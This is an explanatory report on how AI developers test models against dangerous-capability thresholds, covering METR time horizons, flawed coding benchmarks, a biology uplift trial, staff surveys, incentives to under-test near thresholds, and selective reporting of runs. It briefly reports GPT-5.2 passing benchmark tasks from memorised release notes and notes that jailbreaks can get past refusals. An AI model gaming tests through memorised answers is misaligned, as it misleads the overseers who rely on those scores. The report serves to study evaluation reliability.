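Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person needs for it, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Only the ratio of t to h matters, so if the times came from people who worked twice as fast on every task, every model's horizon would halve. With the same task results, the 71-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would fall to about 36 hours, below the 40-hour threshold.

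Smaller conventions also matter. When several people complete the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, and the ordinary average would be about 25% longer. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting those attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would also lengthen the horizons. For most of the longest tasks, METR uses estimated rather than measured human times. When it checked estimates against real times on other tasks, 80% were within a factor of four. Correcting for all this noise might cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, but METR is very unsure.

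Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is harsher and calls the human comparison group "exceedingly small" and biased. The January note defends the work on the grounds that the researchers mainly wanted to know how fast horizons were growing, and that over a range from seconds to hours, a consistent error in the human times barely changes the growth rate. This is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't help with a threshold, where a developer needs one number for one model.

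The choice of curve has less obvious effects. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had actually failed at very easy tasks occasionally, and the curve could fit those failures only by being flatter. A flatter curve also falls more slowly among the long tasks, where there is little data to constrain it. Other reasonable curves give estimates for Opus 4.6 that differ by a factor of about 1.5.

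Some choices barely affect the result. METR gives less weight to tasks that belong to a large family of similar ones, and dropping that rule changes the time horizons by less than 10%. Most of the alternative choices also produce horizons within METR's published intervals, though those intervals are very wide.

An average also hides which tasks a model can do. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If one of the tasks it always solved were a key step in an attack, the average would be the wrong measure. Anthropic's rule for the DNA-screening test instead requires success on all ten pathogens, though a real attacker might need only one.

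Developers can also choose a stricter way to combine results. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and found that some were better at biology and others at hacking or autonomous work. It used the scores achieved by any of them, which made a below-threshold finding harder to reach than if it had tested only the final version.

### What counts as success

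A 50% success rate is only a convention. On its older set of tasks, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and at 27 minutes for 80%. The model would therefore be above a one-hour threshold at 50% success but below it at 80%.

The right success rate depends on the use. An attacker who can try repeatedly, and can tell when an attempt has worked, may be satisfied with well under 50%. A company that wants to hand research to a model without checking every step needs far more than 80%. METR can't measure very high reliability with the tasks it has. Putting the two figures for Opus 4.5 into the curve above gives a horizon of about 7 seconds at 99% success, but that result mostly reflects how unreliable the curve is at that end. To measure this horizon properly, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

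Faulty tasks are common, however. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that developers long used to compare models, and software engineers had already screened it for errors. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

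The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the problem, so a correct solution that used another name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the problem didn't specify.

These faults limit how high a model can score. The 59.4% is 82 problems, or about 16% of the set. If a model couldn't solve any of them honestly, it could score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. If a developer had set an alarm level at 85% on this benchmark, its models might never have reached it, however capable they became.

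But the same benchmark can also overstate models' abilities. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning showed that it had memorized the software's release notes, which named an undisclosed parameter that the tests required. The two errors push the score in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

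OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. It notes that such flaws can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments a developer makes that a model is safe enough.

Automatic tests can also be too generous. METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. The agent's success therefore depended on whether a program or an experienced developer scored its work. For a dangerous task, the better scoring method is the one that more closely matches what the attacker needs. An exploit can be badly written as long as it works.

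### Which outcome a trial reports

In a trial with human participants, researchers must also choose which outcome to treat as the result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five laboratory tasks, without protocols or human guidance, that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

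The researchers registered their main outcome in advance: completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | P = 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
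| A typical task, estimated by a later model | – | – | 1.42 times the success rate (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

(P is the chance of seeing at least this large an advantage for the language-model group if the models made no difference.)

A developer could accurately summarise this trial as "no significant benefit" or as "about 40% more likely to succeed". The researchers couldn't choose the main outcome after seeing the data, and it matches the threat, since an attacker has to complete every step. But only nine people achieved it, four with language models and five without. The interval for that comparison runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.62 times that rate, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect.

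After seeing how few participants finished, Hong and colleagues combined results from all five tasks to produce the 1.42 estimate. This method uses more of the data but depends on more assumptions, and the interval is still consistent with no benefit. Measures of partial progress were more favorable to the models, with participants who had model access ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

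If a developer had set its threshold at a doubling of the success rate, neither the main outcome nor the later estimate would rule out that the models had reached it, because both intervals extend above 2. "No significant difference" is a much weaker claim than "below threshold", though the two are easy to confuse in a summary. The trial is also weak evidence about current models, because it tested models from mid-2025.

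### When the tests run out

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates a safe model from a dangerous one. By its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) considered even its larger set of tasks nearly saturated. A developer can write harder tests, but they take time and money, and the next model may be ready before they are. Until then, the developer has to use other means to decide whether a model is dangerous.

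Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic could easily rule this out for a model that scored below set levels on short tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels. So Anthropic based its finding that the model was below the threshold mainly on staff impressions of how it handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote in the system card that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job with current or near-future tools.

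METR reviewed this argument in May, with access to the survey questions and some other unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with the survey. The lowest answer that employees could give to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered anything from zero to 49%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, the danger could still be substantial. Respondents also learned from the survey that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

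Five of the 16 had given a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact the others in the same way. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the wording "none of the participants" was too strong.

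METR doubts that people can judge such things well even when nobody leads them. In its trial with early-2025 tools, software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. Overestimating AI in this way would make a staff survey overstate the danger, but employees who have had little time with a new model could just as easily miss what it can do.

Anthropic gave two justifications: it already relied on expert judgement for other risks, such as biology, and long research projects are hard to turn into tests. It had also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model and already applied the required level of security. These were the two safeguards its policy required above the threshold, so a mistake about the threshold would have mattered less than usual. Anthropic acknowledged that some employees thought Opus 4.6 might already reach the threshold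 with sufficiently powerful software, or scaffolding, around it, and that an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's score on one test.

The biology finding for the same model also depended on judgement. Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on a range of biology tests but was slightly less helpful to participants in an expert trial. In that trial it still made critical errors that would have ruined a protocol. Anthropic gave weight to these errors and placed the model below its threshold, but admitted that the case was "less clear" than it would like.

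By July, Anthropic was using comparisons with other models as part of its argument. It wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model matched Claude Mythos 5 on automated chemical and biological tests and slightly beat it on some. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in this field because of additional evidence, and since it had placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, it placed Opus 5 below as well. Anthropic said it may skip expensive work such as human trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the assessment. This saves effort, but any error in the finding for Mythos 5 carries over to Opus 5.

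Internal productivity estimates raise the same scoring problems that METR met with GPT-5.6 Sol. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in AI progress was just under a doubling, but the top of its interval was above a doubling, so the finding depended on which figure Anthropic compared with the threshold. METR also objects to the question Anthropic asked about Opus 4.6, because a model that can't replace a researcher might still do all the engineering and run all the experiments while people chose the direction, which could dramatically speed up AI progress.

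Still, there is a good case for using judgement. People who work with a model every day can notice things that no benchmark records, such as whether it loses track of a project after a week or repeats a mistake that someone has already corrected. Their impressions don't always favour the developer. Opus 4.6 saturated Anthropic's hacking tests, and internal testing showed abilities beyond what those tests could measure, including some that Anthropic had expected only later.

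METR eventually agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. METR was persuaded partly by its own testing and partly by the public's months of using the model without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. The evidence from public use was not available when Anthropic made its finding in February.

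## Why might a developer test less hard near a threshold?

A developer whose model scores just under an alarm level has little commercial reason to test it harder. A bigger token budget or a better scaffold will usually either leave the score unchanged or raise it. The developer may pay for another week's work and still be below the alarm level, or the score may rise far enough that the developer must meet every requirement attached to the threshold.

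Suppose that one more week of elicitation has a 20% chance of pushing the model over the threshold, and that a crossing would delay the launch by 60 days. On average, that week would add 12 days of delay (20% of 60), plus the week itself. For a model far below the threshold, the chance is close to zero, so extra testing takes up little more than the testers' time. The developer is therefore most tempted to stop when the model is just below the threshold, where outsiders would learn most from another week of testing.

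### What a crossing costs

The best-documented example is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's name for the stronger safeguards it first applied to Claude Opus 4. Before then, Anthropic had relied on training models to refuse dangerous requests and on security against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic explained when it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards that they call for defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. In its change log for the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) describes its 2024 plans for the classifiers, exemption controls and jailbreak responses that it now applies to CB-1 models. These safeguards take staff and computing power, and the classifiers can block legitimate work. However, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy that it had managed ASL-3 at "reasonable costs".

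A finding that a model was above a higher threshold could have harmed Anthropic far more, because it might have had to stop work while rivals carried on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, says that until February 2026 the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. (A footnote in the policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors weren't taking similar measures.) Anthropic may have been unable to provide some of those safeguards. It cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which says that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

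Crossing a threshold can also limit who may use a model. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. A crossing also attracts publicity, some of it unwelcome. When OpenAI declared a crossing for ChatGPT agent in 2025, Fortune (2025) covered the product as a possible aid to making bioweapons.

Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold may burden a developer less than its policy suggests, because outsiders often can't tell whether the developer has put the required safeguards in place. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of that product's launch, says OpenAI's security standard for the "High" threshold is so vague that a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". If so, a developer could declare a crossing and do less than outsiders assume.

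### Deliberate, motivated or merely rushed

Three developers might each give a model five attempts at a task, see it fail every time, and report that it is below the danger threshold. The first chose five attempts because it suspected that fifty would produce a success. The second stopped because it liked the result, but would have investigated further if the model had succeeded. The third ran out of time because it had only five days before launch. Their published results would be identical, so to tell them apart, a regulator would need internal messages, a test plan written in advance, or a record of how much effort each developer spends on welcome and unwelcome results.

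Even honest people may stop testing because the answer is welcome, if they check surprising results carefully and accept expected ones. Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 had this weakness. It checked only the higher answers, so even if every conversation was fair, it could only move the result towards "below".

Some tests have also been inadequate. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. These are among the easiest elicitation methods to use. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and said it had disclosed the gaps in an internal report.

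Anthropic didn't explain why the techniques were missing, but a shortage of time seems to have been part of the reason. It had also finished a round of tests three days late, and said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. A company that wanted low scores would have had little reason to use the extra days to improve elicitation. But this is Anthropic's own account, and a longer interval also lets a model improve for longer without being tested.

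There appears to be no publicly documented case of a developer deliberately under-eliciting a model to keep it below a danger threshold. Anthropic's review describes shortfalls, and METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey describes a badly designed question and weak evidence, but neither shows that anyone weakened a test on purpose. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) claims that developers design internal tests to confirm that a product is ready to launch, but it argues from commercial incentives and doesn't document a case. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, since the proof would probably be in messages and plans that outsiders rarely see.

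### A test that the developer designs

Even a developer that reports every result honestly can gain from choosing the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who chooses the forensic tests and the questions for witnesses, but must report the full outcome. The judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and convicts if the evidence raises this to 50%. An investigation that always found the truth would produce convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get 60% with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants are then guilty, which just meets the judge's 50% threshold. Convicting is rational for her even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

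A developer can do the same to a regulator. Suppose the regulator thinks a new model is 30% likely to be dangerous, and accepts release if a test brings that down to 10% or less. The developer wants to release the model either way. Its test clears every safe model, and the developer chooses the share m of dangerous models that the test misses. When the test clears a model, the probability that the model is dangerous is

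0.3m / (0.7 + 0.3m)

which equals 10% when m is about 26%. For 1,000 such models, 300 of them dangerous, the choices look like this:

| Dangerous models missed | Models cleared | Dangerous models among them | Danger after clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 700 | 0 | 0% |
| 26% | 778 | 78 | 10% |
| 50% | 850 | 150 | 18% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

A developer using a fully revealing test can release 70% of the models. If the test instead misses 26% of the dangerous ones, the developer can release 78%, and the regulator accepts them all because the share of dangerous models among them is exactly 10%. The additional models released are all dangerous.

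This test leaves the regulator no better off than if it had refused every model. The regulator's 10% limit implies that it considers one dangerous release as bad as nine safe releases are good, so the harm from the 78 dangerous models cancels the benefit of the 700 safe ones. Because the developer controls the test's design, it gets all the value of the testing.

The analysis so far assumes, as Kamenica and Gentzkow do throughout, that the regulator can see the test's design. If it sees only a result of "clear", the developer can quietly move from missing 26% of dangerous models to missing 50%, and get 85% of its models released as long as the regulator believes the results. It would do better still by missing them all. A rational regulator expects this, so it treats a clearance as no evidence, keeps its estimate that a model is dangerous at 30%, and refuses every model. Even a developer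 with a perfect test then gets nothing released, though it would get 70% of its models released if the regulator could check the test. An honest developer therefore has a commercial reason to make its test design checkable.

These numbers are invented. A real developer knows that choices such as a low token cap or a single attempt make its test more likely to miss a dangerous model, even though it doesn't know how many such models the test would miss.

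Real people may also be more trusting than the regulator in this example. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, some participants played researchers, who could manipulate the choice of a sample to win approval from others playing evaluators. The researchers behaved much as theory predicts, but the evaluators did not. Theory predicts that the power to manipulate should sometimes hurt researchers, yet in the experiment they always gained from it. If regulators are like those evaluators, a developer loses little by keeping its design hidden.

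*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) also accounts for the time and cost of research, with drug approval as its main example. A company pays for research, whose results are public, and wants approval whether or not the drug works. If the company decides when to apply and the regulator can only say yes or no, the company stops researching as soon as the evidence is just good enough for a yes. Until then, it continues unless approval looks too unlikely to justify the expense. This is motivated stopping as a deliberate strategy, without any falsified results.

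When research is free and delay does no harm, letting the company decide when the research is finished leads to the approval of too many harmful drugs. A regulator that commits in advance to a standard of evidence gets full information and makes no mistakes. High research costs largely reverse this ranking, because a demanding standard makes companies abandon good products too early. Letting the company decide can then be better for society.

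Some AI tests are cheap and others are expensive. A long automated hacking run can cost about $10, so a regulator could demand many more of them without making anyone abandon a useful model. An eight-week laboratory trial with human participants is much closer in cost to a drug trial. Stopping early is also more attractive in elicitation than in drug research, because better elicitation mostly raises a dangerous-capability score, while new drug data can count for or against approval.

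A regulator with little data of its own can still make exaggeration expensive. Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitability*, consider a company that can manipulate its own study, and an agency that can run only one independent trial. The agency asks the company for its estimate μ of the success rate, runs the trial, records x = 1 for success or 0 for failure, and pays

1 − (μ − x)²

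The developer expects to earn the most by reporting the rate it believes. Suppose it believes that its model succeeds at a dangerous task 30% of the time. Its expected payment is 0.79 if it reports 30%, but about 0.73 if it reports 5%. The agency can multiply the payments until the developer would lose more by lying than it would gain. But this method reveals only what the developer believes, so it can't help if the developer stopped testing before it found out what the model can do. The agency's own trial also has to draw out the model's ability properly.

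### Why developers sometimes declare a crossing anyway

In the calculation above, the test the developer prefers never flags a safe model, because a false alarm would block a release and bring the developer no benefit. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both declared that a model had crossed a threshold, or acted as if it had, when they weren't sure it was dangerous enough to meet that threshold.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having determined that the model required it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that work on the safeguards began before any model needed them, because the company expected its next models to come closer to the threshold. When it had to decide about Opus 4, it had presumably already done much of the work. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a generally critical account,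 quotes the company as calling the step "precautionary and provisional". It also reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that the model had done better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons.

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other software for a user. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is OpenAI's threshold for "High". One employee, quoted by Fortune, thought releasing the model without strong safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible. The safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging risky requests for expert review. OpenAI also treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as "High" and explained the decision in almost the same words.

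OpenAI extended this approach to hacking in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes that coding model as the first OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Reuters reported that in August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

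These decisions are evidence against the idea that developers will always find a way to stay below a threshold. They are weaker evidence about thresholds that would be very expensive to cross, because in each case the company could still sell its product. Astra is the best counterexample, since Critical is a much more serious label than High, but even Astra launched, with its hacking abilities restricted. Anthropic has been less willing to assume as a precaution that its models have crossed CB-2. That is consistent with higher costs making declarations rarer, but also with Anthropic's explanation that its models showed disqualifying weaknesses.

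Developers have several reasons to test hard for dangerous abilities. Customers and investors pay for capable models, and the skills that make a model good at programming overlap heavily with the skills needed for hacking or automating AI research. A developer has much less commercial reason to find out how well its model can plan the release of a pathogen. Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can also save work, because a developer that already has the required safeguards no longer needs expensive tests to show that they are unnecessary.

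It can earn praise too. NTI's *Risky Business* called OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent an example for other developers, specifically because OpenAI had acted without definitive evidence. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit security organisation.)

Fear of an incident may also deter a developer from biasing its tests. In the example of 1,000 models, the biased test let the developer release 78 more models, all of them dangerous. If each dangerous release costs the developer more in lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation than a release earns, the biased test loses money and the developer will prefer the revealing one. A regulator that knows this can trust a clearance even without seeing the test's design. But the expected cost may not be large enough, because victims may be unable to trace an attack to a particular model and no company could pay for the damage from a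 pandemic.

### Changing what the threshold triggers

Requiring safeguards whenever the developer is unsure can weaken the incentive. In 2025, Anthropic's rule applied ASL-3 if a model reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under such a rule, a weak test shouldn't lead to lighter safeguards, because it can't show that the model is far enough below the threshold. But the developer still decides what "sufficiently far" means, so the rule gives it a reason to overrate its own tests.

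In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, which made crossing some thresholds less consequential for the company. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's justifications was that the earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. This is an unusually direct admission of the incentive from a developer, though it doesn't concede that any finding was wrong.

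Anthropic also argued that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high, and by the time slower studies finished, more powerful models were available. A pause that depends on a model clearly crossing a threshold is hard to justify, inside or outside the company, when the evidence stays inconclusive for years.

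The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, but stronger security, against theft by states, is now a recommendation for the industry. The change is clearest for automated AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a documented case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 raised the threshold to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and replaced the required case with a promise to pursue goals in a published roadmap that Anthropic can revise. Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the overall danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead.

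Milder consequences for crossing a threshold should make candid findings easier, but they also make the findings less useful as protection. If crossing a threshold triggered nothing, a developer would have no reason to avoid it, and knowing about it would make nobody safer unless the public or a government acted. thezvi objects that Anthropic has abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous (thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Williams and Freund also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. On balance, they still prefer it to keeping a promise that they doubted Anthropic would honour.

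The pressure may also shift to other judgements. Anthropic can now justify a release partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk competitors already create, which gives it a reason to make a low estimate of the added risk. When it makes this argument, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, must approve the report. Version 3.0 required outside review only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report, so a company that disliked outside review would also want its model to stay below the "highly capable" line. Anthropic reduced this problem in April by allowing the Trust to request a review.

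Mythos 5.2 is an early test of the AI research threshold, which has lighter consequences for a developer that crosses it, and the result is mixed. Anthropic reversed its below-threshold finding within a day, which would have been much harder if the reversal had triggered a pause. But its first finding was still "below", and it made the correction in a stock-market filing, where a misleading statement can lead to legal trouble with investors.

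## How can test runs be reported selectively, and has it happened?

A developer that tests a model thoroughly can still mislead readers by publishing only some of the results, even if every published number is true. For example, if it tests three checkpoints with two scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, it has 18 scores for a single task, and its system card may include only one.

A developer that wants a low score can select in several ways:

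- report an earlier or weaker checkpoint than the one it releases
- report a simple scaffold or a low setting when customers can buy a stronger one
- leave out the test on which the model came closest to the threshold
- publish before trying a better scaffold, or hold the report back until after the launch
- repeat a run that gave an alarming score, or throw it out as faulty, without mentioning it
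- report only the results of a model that already refuses dangerous requests

Many omissions are innocent. Servers crash, graders break, and readers don't need an account of every trial run. Results become biased when the decision to drop a run depends on its score, for example if testers look for bugs only in the runs that scored high.

A company selling a model wants the highest score. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) gives several examples of companies reporting results in ways that favored their own models. OpenAI announced that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. It had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, but not the other models in the comparison. Under the same conditions as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus's scores with those from GPT-4's original release, although a newer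 version of GPT-4 beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had results.

A low score supports a finding that a model is below a danger threshold, and crossing the threshold can be expensive. A company may therefore have reason to quote its highest score in the launch announcement and its lowest in the system card.

### Five runs and one published score

Suppose a developer runs a danger test five times with the same model and the same settings. The model's true score is 50%, and each run has a standard error of 5 points. A single run will fall below 45% about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

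1 − (1 − 0.16)^5 ≈ 58%

and the lowest of the five averages about 44%. If the alarm level is 45%, a developer that publishes only its lowest run will usually report a model below the level, although the true score is five points above it. The highest of the five averages about 56%. The company could advertise 56% and report 44% to a regulator without changing anything about the model or the test.

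| Runs | Chance that the lowest is below 45% | Average lowest score | Lowest score as unusual as 45% on one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 29% | 47% | 43% |
| 5 | 58% | 44% | 41% |
| 10 | 82% | 42% | 39% |
| 20 | 97% | 41% | 38% |

A reader who knows that 44% was the lowest of five runs can correct for the selection, but one who thinks there was only one run will take it at face value. The lowest of five runs is on average 5.8 points below the true score, so a reasonable estimate of the true score is about 50%. If that is the true score, the lowest of five would have to fall to about 41% to be as surprising as a single run at 45%. Publishing all five scores is better still, because their average has a standard error of only 2.2 points and would fall below 45% about 1% of the time.

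The correction works only if the runs are equivalent. If the five runs used different scaffolds or token budgets, the highest score would usually be the best guide to what an attacker could get from the model, and an average would understate it. The developer also has to count every run, including those it stopped early. A regulator has to trust that count unless the developer registered the runs in advance or hands over its logs.

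### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best evidence that AI companies test many versions of a model and publish only one version's score comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site estimates a rating for each model from its wins and losses.

Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the unreleased models to their developers. They found 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when a separate leaderboard for images was included. A company could test all its variants on real users, release the one it preferred and leave the other scores unpublished.

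How much this raises a score is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it by drawing scores at random around 1,200 and keeping the highest. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena, which ran the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these gains depend on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

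Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real site, using models from Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between the two entries. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical pair overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a company still benefits from this noise if it can publish only the higher of two scores.

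LMArena's 11 points measure only the gain from luck. A variant that really is better than the others will keep its lead however many people vote, and LMArena thinks helping companies find their best model is a good use of the site. This defence is fair as long as the published score belongs to the model that people can use. Similarly, a developer does nothing wrong by building ten versions of a model and releasing the least dangerous one. The low score misleads if it belongs to an unreleased version, or if it was lucky and nobody repeats the test. Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes after a release, so luck affects its ratings less over time, but a score in a system card stays the same until somebody runs the test again.

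LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy published in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. In an earlier reply, it had said that it publishes only the score of the model that a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that a company could still choose which model to release by its score and leave the rest unpublished.

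### Which version and which setting

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how much a result can depend on which checkpoint is tested. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, finishing 22 of the 32 steps on average. It never completed Cooling Tower, a second practice network that includes industrial control systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint with the same name had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

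The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself, because two equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour more than one time in ten. The first completions of Cooling Tower make luck a less likely explanation. If a threshold had required a model to complete both networks, the April checkpoint would have been below it and the May checkpoint above it. AISI published both results and said which checkpoint each came from, so this isn't selective reporting. But a developer that had both results and published only the April one could have given a true but badly outdated account of its model.

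A similar problem arises when a company sells a model in a stronger setting than the one it tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes "gpt-5-thinking-pro" as the company's reasoning model using extra computing power in parallel. OpenAI wrote that it had not repeated its safety evaluations in this setting because the results for the ordinary setting were "strong proxies". *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post about the later GPT-5.4 Pro, objects that OpenAI charged much more for Pro and listed it as a separate model. The writers later conceded that they should have looked harder into what Pro models are.

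Whether the ordinary setting is a good proxy probably depends on the test, because extra computing power helps much more on some tests than on others. By April 2026, OpenAI was using this proxy more selectively. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company still generally relies on results from the ordinary setting, but tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially affect the risk. OpenAI disclosed the gap, but readers can't tell how large it is without a Pro score for comparison.

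### Before or after safeguards

OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test by refusing to answer. If OpenAI had published only that score, readers could have mistaken refusal for ignorance. An attacker may get around refusals with a jailbreak or by stealing the model, so a below-threshold finding has to be based on what the model can do without its safeguards. Results with safeguards in place show how well the safeguards work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting biological and chemical tests, warns that publishing only these results makes a model look less dangerous than it may become if somebody finds a jailbreak.

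Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, reviewed which kind of result companies had published. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and their findings come from model reports available in early 2025:

| Developer and models | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | yes | yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | yes, on an undefined "low-refusal" version | no |
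| Google, Gemini 1.5 | no | yes |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | unclear | unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | no | basic tests only |
| DeepSeek, R1 | no | no |

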